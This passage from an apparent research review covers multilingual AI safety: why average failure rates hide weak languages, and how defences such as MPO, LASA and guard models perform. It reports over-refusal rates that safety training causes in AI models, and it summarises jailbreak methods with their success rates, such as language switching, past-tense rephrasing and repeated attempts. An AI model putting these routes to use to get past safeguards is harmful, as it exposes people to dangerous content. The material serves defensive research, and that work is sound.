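
### Why averages mislead

If only the average mattered, testing would be cheap. A developer could draw 299 tests at random from all languages and categories, and if none failed, conclude with 95% confidence that the average failure rate was below 1%. But an average can be low while one language is almost unprotected. If a model fails on 1% of harmful requests in 99 languages and on 60% in one more, its average failure rate is

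(99 × 1% + 60%) / 100 = 1.59%

An attacker can choose the one weak language and succeed 60% of the time. Weighting the average by use hides this weakness further. If one request in 10,000 is in that language, the overall attack success rate is 1.006%.

Kreutzer and colleagues' audit shows how much the weighting can matter. The table gives the share of correct text in three of the audited datasets, calculated in two ways.

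| Dataset | Every language counts equally | Larger languages count more | Languages with no correct text in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29.3% | 53.5% | 7 of 65 |
| mC4 | 72.4% | 92.7% | 0 of 48 |
| OSCAR | 87.2% | 98.7% | 7 of 51 |

OSCAR looks almost perfect when larger languages are given more weight, but seven of its languages had no usable text in the sample. Migone similarly found that safety failures were concentrated in certain language families, so a model's average understates the risk in those families. Mustafa and Wu recommend that benchmarks report each language separately.

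An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, ten attempts have a 9.6% chance of getting past it at least once, and 100 attempts have a 63.4% chance. If it fails on 60% of attempts, three attempts have a 93.6% chance.

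Repeated attempts are not fully independent, because a model may refuse some requests however often someone asks. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion rephrased harmful requests in the past tense, 57% of them succeeded against GPT-4o on the first attempt and 88% within 20 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, practically 100% would have succeeded by then.

Switching languages came closer to the formula. In the 2023 test by Yong, Menghini and Bach, GPT-4 answered 16%, 29%, 43% and 53% of harmful requests in four low-resource languages. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, at least one of the four attempts would succeed for

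1 − 0.84 × 0.71 × 0.57 × 0.47 ≈ 84%

of requests. The measured figure was 79%. Each additional weak language therefore gave an attacker nearly a fresh chance, at least with that model.

### Whether developers need full coverage

Developers may not need separate data for all 7,000 languages. Safety training partly transfers between languages, data from a related language can make up for what is missing, and models can now produce training examples cheaply.

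There is good evidence that safety training in English transfers to other widely spoken languages. *All Languages Matter* found some transfer in 2023, though it concluded that other languages still needed safety work of their own. Since then, the gap between languages on MultiJail, whose low-resource languages are widely spoken, has nearly vanished in most of the strongest models. Migone measured high bypass rates in 78 low-resource languages, which suggests weaker transfer there, though bad translations may explain part of those rates. Small models also seem to stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in the languages they know worst, so transfer probably requires some minimum command of the language. Nobody has established how much the leading models of late 2026 need.

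In many of the rarest languages, models still understand too little to give a useful harmful answer, so developers could start with the languages that models are likely to handle. Covering the 203 combinations of language and script with at least 10,000 documents in FineWeb2 would take about 850,000 tests, fewer than half the number of responses in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The cut-off is arbitrary, and transfer from other languages can give a model some ability in languages below it. But the calculation shows that far better coverage than today's is feasible.

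Data from related languages helps with grammar and vocabulary but not much with local slang and law, and many languages have no well-resourced relative. Training a model on a new language can also weaken its existing safeguards. The systematic review cites an experiment in which this happened even though the training data was harmless.

The results for synthetic data depend on its quality. In one Hindi project that the review describes, 40,000 carefully filtered machine-translated examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, training open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points when the researchers left in ambiguous refusals. Good results require a model that writes the language well and a filter that recognises the model's mistakes. Both exist for Hindi, but a language with 50 web pages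 may have neither, so synthetic data is least reliable for the languages where developers have no alternative.

Even if transfer works, somebody has to verify it. A developer could test a random sample of languages instead of all of them. If it tested 299 randomly chosen languages and found none unsafe, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all languages, or about 70, were unsafe. At 299 tests per language in each of 14 categories, the sample would require about 1.25 million tests instead of 29.3 million. It would not identify the remaining unsafe languages, which an attacker could still look for. In practice, researchers choose languages for which they can find translators and speakers, and models are probably safer in those than in the rest.

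### Who pays for a small language

Much of the cost of covering a language doesn't depend on how many people speak it. Suppose, for illustration, that native speakers can write and check a basic set of safety data for $100,000. For a language with 80 million speakers, that is about an eighth of a cent per speaker. For one with 5,000 speakers, it is $20 per speaker, which is probably more than a company could earn from each of them.

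Income differences widen the gap. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) notes that languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online, so the languages that need the most work are often spoken by people who can pay the least. Serving them may also cost more, because many of these languages need more tokens per word and each added language leaves less of the model's capacity for the others.

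This calculation leaves out part of the benefit. Someone who uses a small language to get past a safeguard can harm people who don't speak it, so safeguards in that language are worth more than its speakers would pay. But the developer pays for all of the work, and the benefit is spread over everyone the attack might have harmed. Commercial incentives alone will therefore tend to leave small languages underprotected.

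Shared funding could help. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, made a joint commitment, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). They aim to let an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages use AI in their own language and voice within five years. They plan to build openly licensed datasets, so developers would not each have to pay to collect the same text.

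The joint statement *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* argues that technology is no longer the barrier and that progress now requires a decision to invest. That is plausible for languages with millions of speakers and an established written form. Where almost no text exists, funders can pay people to write and record it, but the work will take time. A goal set as a number of people also favours larger languages, since thousands of small ones add little to the total.

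On safety, the commitment mainly covers privacy, consent and control over data. Its announcement includes no target for refusing harmful requests, even though a model's harmful answers also become more useful as its command of a language improves.

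## Methods for making safeguards hold across languages

A developer can repair a weak safeguard by training the model further or by adding a separate check around the model. A repair made through training stays in the model when other people download it, though they can remove the repair with more training. A separate check is easier to update, but it protects only the services that run it.

### Copying the strength of a preference from English

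Safety training often shows a model a safe and an unsafe response to the same request and makes the safe one more probable, commonly through direct preference optimisation (DPO). In Swahili or Bengali, most available pairs are machine translations, so the model also learns from the translator's mistakes. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by using English to set a target for each pair.

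For a request x with a safe response s and an unsafe response u, they define the reward gap as

gap = log P(s | x) / |s| − log P(u | x) / |u|

P is the probability the model gives to the whole response, and |s| and |u| are the lengths of the responses in tokens. Each term is therefore an average per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap averaged 1.58 in English, which means that a typical token of the safe response was about 4.9 times (e^1.58) as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili, the gap was 0.05 and the ratio only 1.05, so the model barely preferred the safe response. Languages with smaller gaps tended to have higher attack success rates:

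| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward gap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% |

Training then minimises

loss = average of (β × gap_target − gap_English)² + average of ‖h − h₀‖²

The first term compares the same example in two languages. The gap in the target language comes from the model being trained, while the English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so it stays fixed. The constant β scales the comparison. In the second term, h is the model's activation for the last token of the English request, and h₀ is the same activation in the frozen copy. This term penalises changes to how the model processes English.

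Suppose β is 1, the English gap is 1.58 and the Swahili gap is 0.05. The first term is then 1.53², or about 2.34. If training widens the Swahili gap to 1.00, the term falls to 0.34, and it reaches zero when the Swahili gap equals the English gap of 1.58. Beyond that it rises again, so the term does not reward a stronger preference in Swahili than in English.

Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English pairs into six languages with Google Translate and trained several models on the combined 700 pairs. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail.

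| Language | Original model | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

The model lost little general ability. Across the six target languages, the average score on exam questions fell from 45.4% to 44.7%, while the score on mathematics problems rose from 40.1% to 44.7%. Dropping the second term of the loss made the model slightly safer but worse at conversation.

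Two features of the tests may make the method look better than it is. The ability tests don't focus on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal. The attack success rate counts any response other than a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, so part of the improvement may come from clear refusals replacing garbled text. The gain was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, which was safer to begin with. Its average attack success rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%.

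The method also needs a target language in which the model is already fairly safe. When Zhao and colleagues used Bengali instead of English as the target for Llama, the average attack success rate against the model rose from 31.9% to 58.2%.

### Training on many languages at once

Another approach is to produce far more safety data. Translating this data is harder than ordinary translation because a well-trained model often refuses to translate a harmful request. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a pipeline that removes the harmful terms from a request, translates the rest, and fills the gaps with terms in the target language, some of which refer to local groups or events. Filling the same gaps with innocent terms produces a harmless request in nearly the same words, so models trained on the data can also learn what not to refuse.

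The researchers used this data, which covers 44 languages, to fine-tune several open models on refusals and helpful answers. They then trained the models with DPO on the models' own responses. The table gives average attack success and over-refusal rates on a separate test in 60 languages, and scores on English mathematics problems.

| Model | Stage | Attack success | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
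|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| | Fine-tuned | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| | With DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Original | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| | Fine-tuned | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| | With DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Apertus 8B | Original | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| | Fine-tuned | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| | With DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |

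Fine-tuning made all three models much harder to attack, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. DPO reversed most of that increase in Llama and all of it in Apertus, but Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. The measured over-refusal rates are probably overestimates, since safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

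The loss in mathematics was large and mostly permanent. The researchers suspect the general instruction data they mixed in was poor quality, which would make the loss avoidable, but they didn't test this.

Safety improved almost as much in languages outside the training set as in the 44 languages within it. Training on English alone seems to transfer less well. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that English-only training did not make models safe in other languages, even for the categories of harm it covered. Transfer was better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Training on 44 languages may therefore work well partly because they include relatives of many others. If so, it would help least with languages that have no well-resourced relative.

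Some methods need less translated material. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses only the requests from XSafety, without model responses from an outside source. This removes one source of translation errors, but the requests still have to be accurate.

### Training against disturbed activations

A model trained to refuse a fixed set of jailbreaks may still comply with new ones. Latent adversarial training tries to prevent this by altering the model's activations during training. One procedure searches for small changes to the activations that would push the model towards a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite them.

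In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic. After each language, they trained the model on ordinary conversations to preserve its abilities. They used Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese only for testing.

The most successful version reduced the average attack success rate across all nine languages by 75%, from an already low 4.1% to 1.0%. The paper reports the 75% as the reduction for the six languages used in training, but the rates it lists for those languages give 67%. Scores on exam questions stayed about the same or improved slightly in most comparisons.

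The same training in English alone raised the attack success rate from 4.7% to 7.0% in English and from 4.5% to 6.1% in Spanish. Dunca and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise a narrow set of English jailbreaks. When they translated the ordinary conversations into the other languages, the average reduction across the nine languages was only 53%, probably because the translation software often produced nonsense in languages with less data.

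The experiment gives little evidence about low-resource languages. Attacks on the original model succeeded only 0.5% of the time in Swahili and 0.4% in Amharic, far below the English rate. Llama 2 probably understood few of the requests, which came from the same translation software. The automatic grader was also inaccurate in both languages.

### Training where meaning is least tied to language

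Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, tried to make safety training transfer to languages it doesn't cover. They translated a set of requests into several languages and recorded the activations at every layer. At each layer they calculated two silhouette scores, one with the activations grouped by request and the other with them grouped by language. They chose the layer with the largest difference:

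chosen layer = the layer with the highest (silhouette by request − silhouette by language)

At this layer, the activations for the same question in English and Swahili are more similar than those for two different English questions. It was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it lay between 43% and 68% of the way through each model tested.

Yang and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the activations at that layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Finally, they trained the model to use the classifier's output when writing a response. All the safety data was in English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail for these methods in two languages outside the training data.

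| Model and language | Original | DPO | MPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 39% | 15% | 14% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 46% | 19% | 28% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | 27% | 15% | 16% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili | 56% | 47% | 46% | 13% |

MPO did much worse in Swahili here than in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which included Swahili in the training data. The two studies used different settings, but the contrast suggests that MPO mainly strengthens safeguards in the languages it trains on. LASA transferred better, although requests from a harder set still got past Qwen's safeguards 25% of the time in Swahili.

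The classifier can detect harm only if the model represents the meaning of a request. In the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's Swahili exam score and then levelled off. LASA should therefore help most in languages that a model understands but has had little safety training in. It will probably help much less in a language like Yoruba, where some small models lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

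LASA was also weaker when the harm was only implied. For emoji prompts whose meaning took several steps to work out, it lowered attack success from 33% to 11%, while another training method lowered it to 4%. General ability stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues tested only clearly harmful or clearly harmless requests, so the effect on borderline questions is unknown.

Other methods treat English safety knowledge as a proxy for safety knowledge in other languages. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists one from 2025 called E-Proxy. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) adjusts only neurons that are involved in safety across several languages, using 802 English examples and their translations. *One Anchor for All* (2026) adjusts similar neurons in models that also process images, using only English data, and reports gains in languages outside the training data.

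All these methods depend on a link inside the model between English and the target language. Oppong and colleagues found that this link was weak for Twi, Hausa and Amharic in the small models they studied. A developer therefore can't assume that training on English will repair safeguards in such languages, and needs to test each one. The calibrated gate, which adds a harmfulness direction without retraining the model, has the same limitation.

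### Guard models and translated training data

Developers can add a guard model even to a model they can't retrain, but guard models often cover few languages. Meta's Llama Guard supports eight, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish. *PolyGuard* (2025) extended coverage to 17 languages with a training set of 1.91 million exchanges between users and models. It matched or outperformed existing guard models on many tests, but its data relies heavily on machine translation, according to *PL-Guard*.

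Jiang and colleagues measured how much translated data helps. They trained a small detector on 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and on translations of those prompts into ten languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili. The detector was trained to represent jailbreaks similarly across languages and differently from harmless prompts. They then tested the detector on 60 new prompts in each of the 11 languages and compared it with existing tools.

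Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on English only | 97.2% | 10.6% |
| Trained with plain translations | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Trained with checked translations | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5, asked whether each prompt is safe | 91.6% | 99.7% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 95.1% | 52.7% |
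| OpenAI's moderation tool | 95.0% | 28.5% |

When trained only on English data, the detector caught about 35 of the 330 jailbreaks. Thirty of the 330 were in English, so it must have missed nearly all of those in other languages. Plain machine translation fixed most of this problem. To improve on it, Jiang and colleagues translated each prompt back into English and kept only translations that preserved the prompt's meaning and its effect on a model.

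The advantage of the checked translations is less certain than the table suggests. With them, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.5% in the best of five runs but 97.3% on average. A single run with plain translations scored 96.7%. The low recall of OpenAI's tool may also have causes other than language, because the tool targets harmful content in general, while this test is about jailbreaks.

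The detector also worked fairly well in languages it had not seen. When the researchers left out one language at a time, the average F1 score was 97.1%. The detector did worst in Burmese, where it missed five of 30 jailbreaks and flagged two of 30 harmless prompts. The jailbreaks in every language were translations from the same English collection, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle attacks that native speakers invent.

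Most requests in ordinary use are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can block many of them. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A detector with 97.3% recall that flags one in 330 harmless requests would stop 973 jailbreaks and block about 3,000 harmless requests. With the Burmese error rates, it would stop about 830 jailbreaks and block roughly 67,000 harmless requests. Thirty prompts are too few to measure those rates precisely, but the example shows how a modest weakness in one language can cause many more of its speakers' harmless requests to be blocked.

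### Translating before checking

A service can also translate each request into English and pass the translation to an English guard model. This uses the best available classifier for every language and needs no safety data in them, but it adds a delay and depends on the translator. The share of harmful requests it catches is

share caught = t × d + (1 − t) × m

Here t is the share of translations that keep the harmful meaning, d is the share of those that the guard model catches, and m is the share it catches among the rest. If t is 70%, d is 95% and m is 10%, the service catches 69.5% of harmful requests, more than a guard model that reads the original language and catches half. But if t falls to 40%, the service catches 44%, and checking the original language directly works better.

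*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) warns that translation may change or remove a prompt's harmful intent. MultiJail's question about hot-wiring lost its harmful intent when translated into Bengali. Slang and mixed languages are likely to cause more such errors. Translation can also change how a judge rates responses, as it did in Yoruba.

A service can check both the original request and its translation, and block the request if either check flags it. If the two checks miss 50% and 30% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, 15% get through. False alarms also add up, so rates of 3% and 1% would become about 4%.

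*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that translating requests and processing them in English helped small models and low-resource languages but did little for Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Larger models can probably understand more requests in their original language, so they gain less from translation, which can still introduce errors.

### Defences carried over from English

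Developers often test a defence in English and then use it in every language. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2025) tested two simple defences across ten languages and six models. The first defence prompts the model to check its own response for harm. The table shows the share of unsafe responses before and after this defence was applied, calculated from the study's percentage changes.

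| Model and type of request | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, requests written as logical formulas | 61.0% → 20.0% | 61.0% → 11.5% | 63.0% → 15.5% | 62.0% → 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, direct requests | 11.5% → 27.5% | 20.0% → 11.0% | 44.5% → 36.0% | 17.0% → 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompts designed to prevent refusal | 47.5% → 84.5% | 87.0% → 87.5% | 87.5% → 84.0% | 85.5% → 87.0% |

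The defence helped GPT-4o in every language, but it made Qwen safer in Swahili and less safe in English. With Llama, it failed almost completely in three of these languages and made the model much less safe in English. English results therefore don't show whether a defence works in other languages. The researchers suggest that weaker models follow the checking instruction less well. Languages with high unsafe rates before the defence generally still had high rates afterwards (a correlation of 0.88).

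The second defence was a small classifier that reads the finished response. The researchers trained it on Qwen2.5 7B's responses to direct requests. On other models' responses to direct requests, the best version caught 89% of unsafe or invalid responses, but only 55% of the responses it flagged were unsafe or invalid. It did better on responses to jailbreaks. A classifier may therefore need retraining for each model as well as for each language.

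### The unequal cost of safety training

A safeguard can also make harmless answers less useful, and the loss may be greater in some languages than in others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured it by comparing each model with a version whose refusal direction they had removed. Both versions answered harmless questions that look harmful, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer. For a language L,

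safety cost(L) = P(the version without the refusal direction gives the more helpful answer)

Both versions of a model share its general weakness in a language, so comparing them isolates the effect of refusal. Yoon and colleagues tested English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The table shows how much larger the negative effect of refusal was, on average, in the five non-English languages than in English.

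| Model | All answers, percentage points | Answers of similar length, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, safeguards had worse side effects for users of other languages than for English users. There was almost no difference in Llama 3.3, and in Qwen3 the side effects were worst for English users. These results don't support Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that users of other languages are consistently worse affected. The mild side effects for other languages in Qwen3 are only partly good news, because its safeguards also tended to do less in those languages.

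In many languages, safety training reduced usefulness more and improved safety less than it did in English, so their speakers got less protection and less useful answers. Refusals explained most of the lost usefulness on the hardest questions. On the other two sets of questions, both versions of the model usually answered, but the safety-trained one tended to give fewer practical details or cover less of the subject, which a test that counts only over-refusals would miss.

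Removing one direction is an imperfect way to undo safety training, so the researchers also trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether their training data included English safety data. The penalty from safety training was highest in English, the language of that data, at 57.9%, and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. It may therefore depend more on how a developer trains a model than on any general disadvantage of other languages. None of the five languages in the main test is in MultiJail's low-resource group, so the penalty in languages such as Swahili remains unmeasured.

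### Limiting service in languages a model handles badly

If no repair works well enough in a language, a developer can limit what the model does in that language. A mild form of this is already common. Zhao and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 treat the languages targeted in their study as out of scope and call for further safety work before the models are deployed in them. But the models still answer in those languages, so declaring them out of scope doesn't protect users by itself.

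A stricter developer could block every request in such a language. Suppose a service receives a million requests in it, 1,000 of them harmful, and the model would give a harmful answer to 30% of those. The block would prevent 300 harmful answers and turn away 999,000 harmless requests, or 3,330 for each harmful answer prevented. That might be justified if the answers would help someone build a mass-casualty weapon, but not if they were insulting messages. An attacker who knows other languages, or has translation software, can also switch to another weak language, so the block works only if it covers all of them.

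Blocking a language would also affect people who don't speak it. Language detectors sometimes mistake a widely spoken language for a related one with few speakers, so a block on the smaller language could stop more messages in the larger language than in the smaller one.

The main objection to blocking is that it excludes people who have no other language to use. Many of them already pay more per word and get worse answers. The languages most likely to fail a safety test are those in which companies have invested least, so a block would penalize speakers for the companies' neglect. Blocking also conflicts with a goal that several leading developers endorsed in September 2026, which is to let billions more people use AI in their own language.

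Some restriction is easier to justify when the model's answers could harm the user. A person who asks about a child's medicine and receives a fluent answer with the wrong dose may be worse off than one who receives no answer. This justifies limits on medical advice, but not on help with a letter or a school exercise. Limiting answers by subject requires a classifier that can recognise the subject in that language, which the developer may not have.

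A developer could instead restrict the model's actions, for example by requiring approval before it fetches a web page or sends a message. These restrictions don't depend on recognising the subject of a request, and they address a weakness that Nawal and colleagues found in the closed models they tested, which fetched harmful pages much more often in lower-resource languages than in English.

Another option is for the model to accept prompts in the user's language but reply in a language it writes better. In the same study, closed models gave somewhat fewer harmful answers when they had to reply in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* also reports that forcing a small model to reply in the user's language can make it less safe. Bilingual users keep part of the service under this approach, but people who can't read the second language get little from it.

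Any restriction also reduces the feedback that would show whether the model has improved. To know when to lift it, a developer would need regular tests in the language, with native speakers checking both the harmful answers and the refusals of harmless requests.
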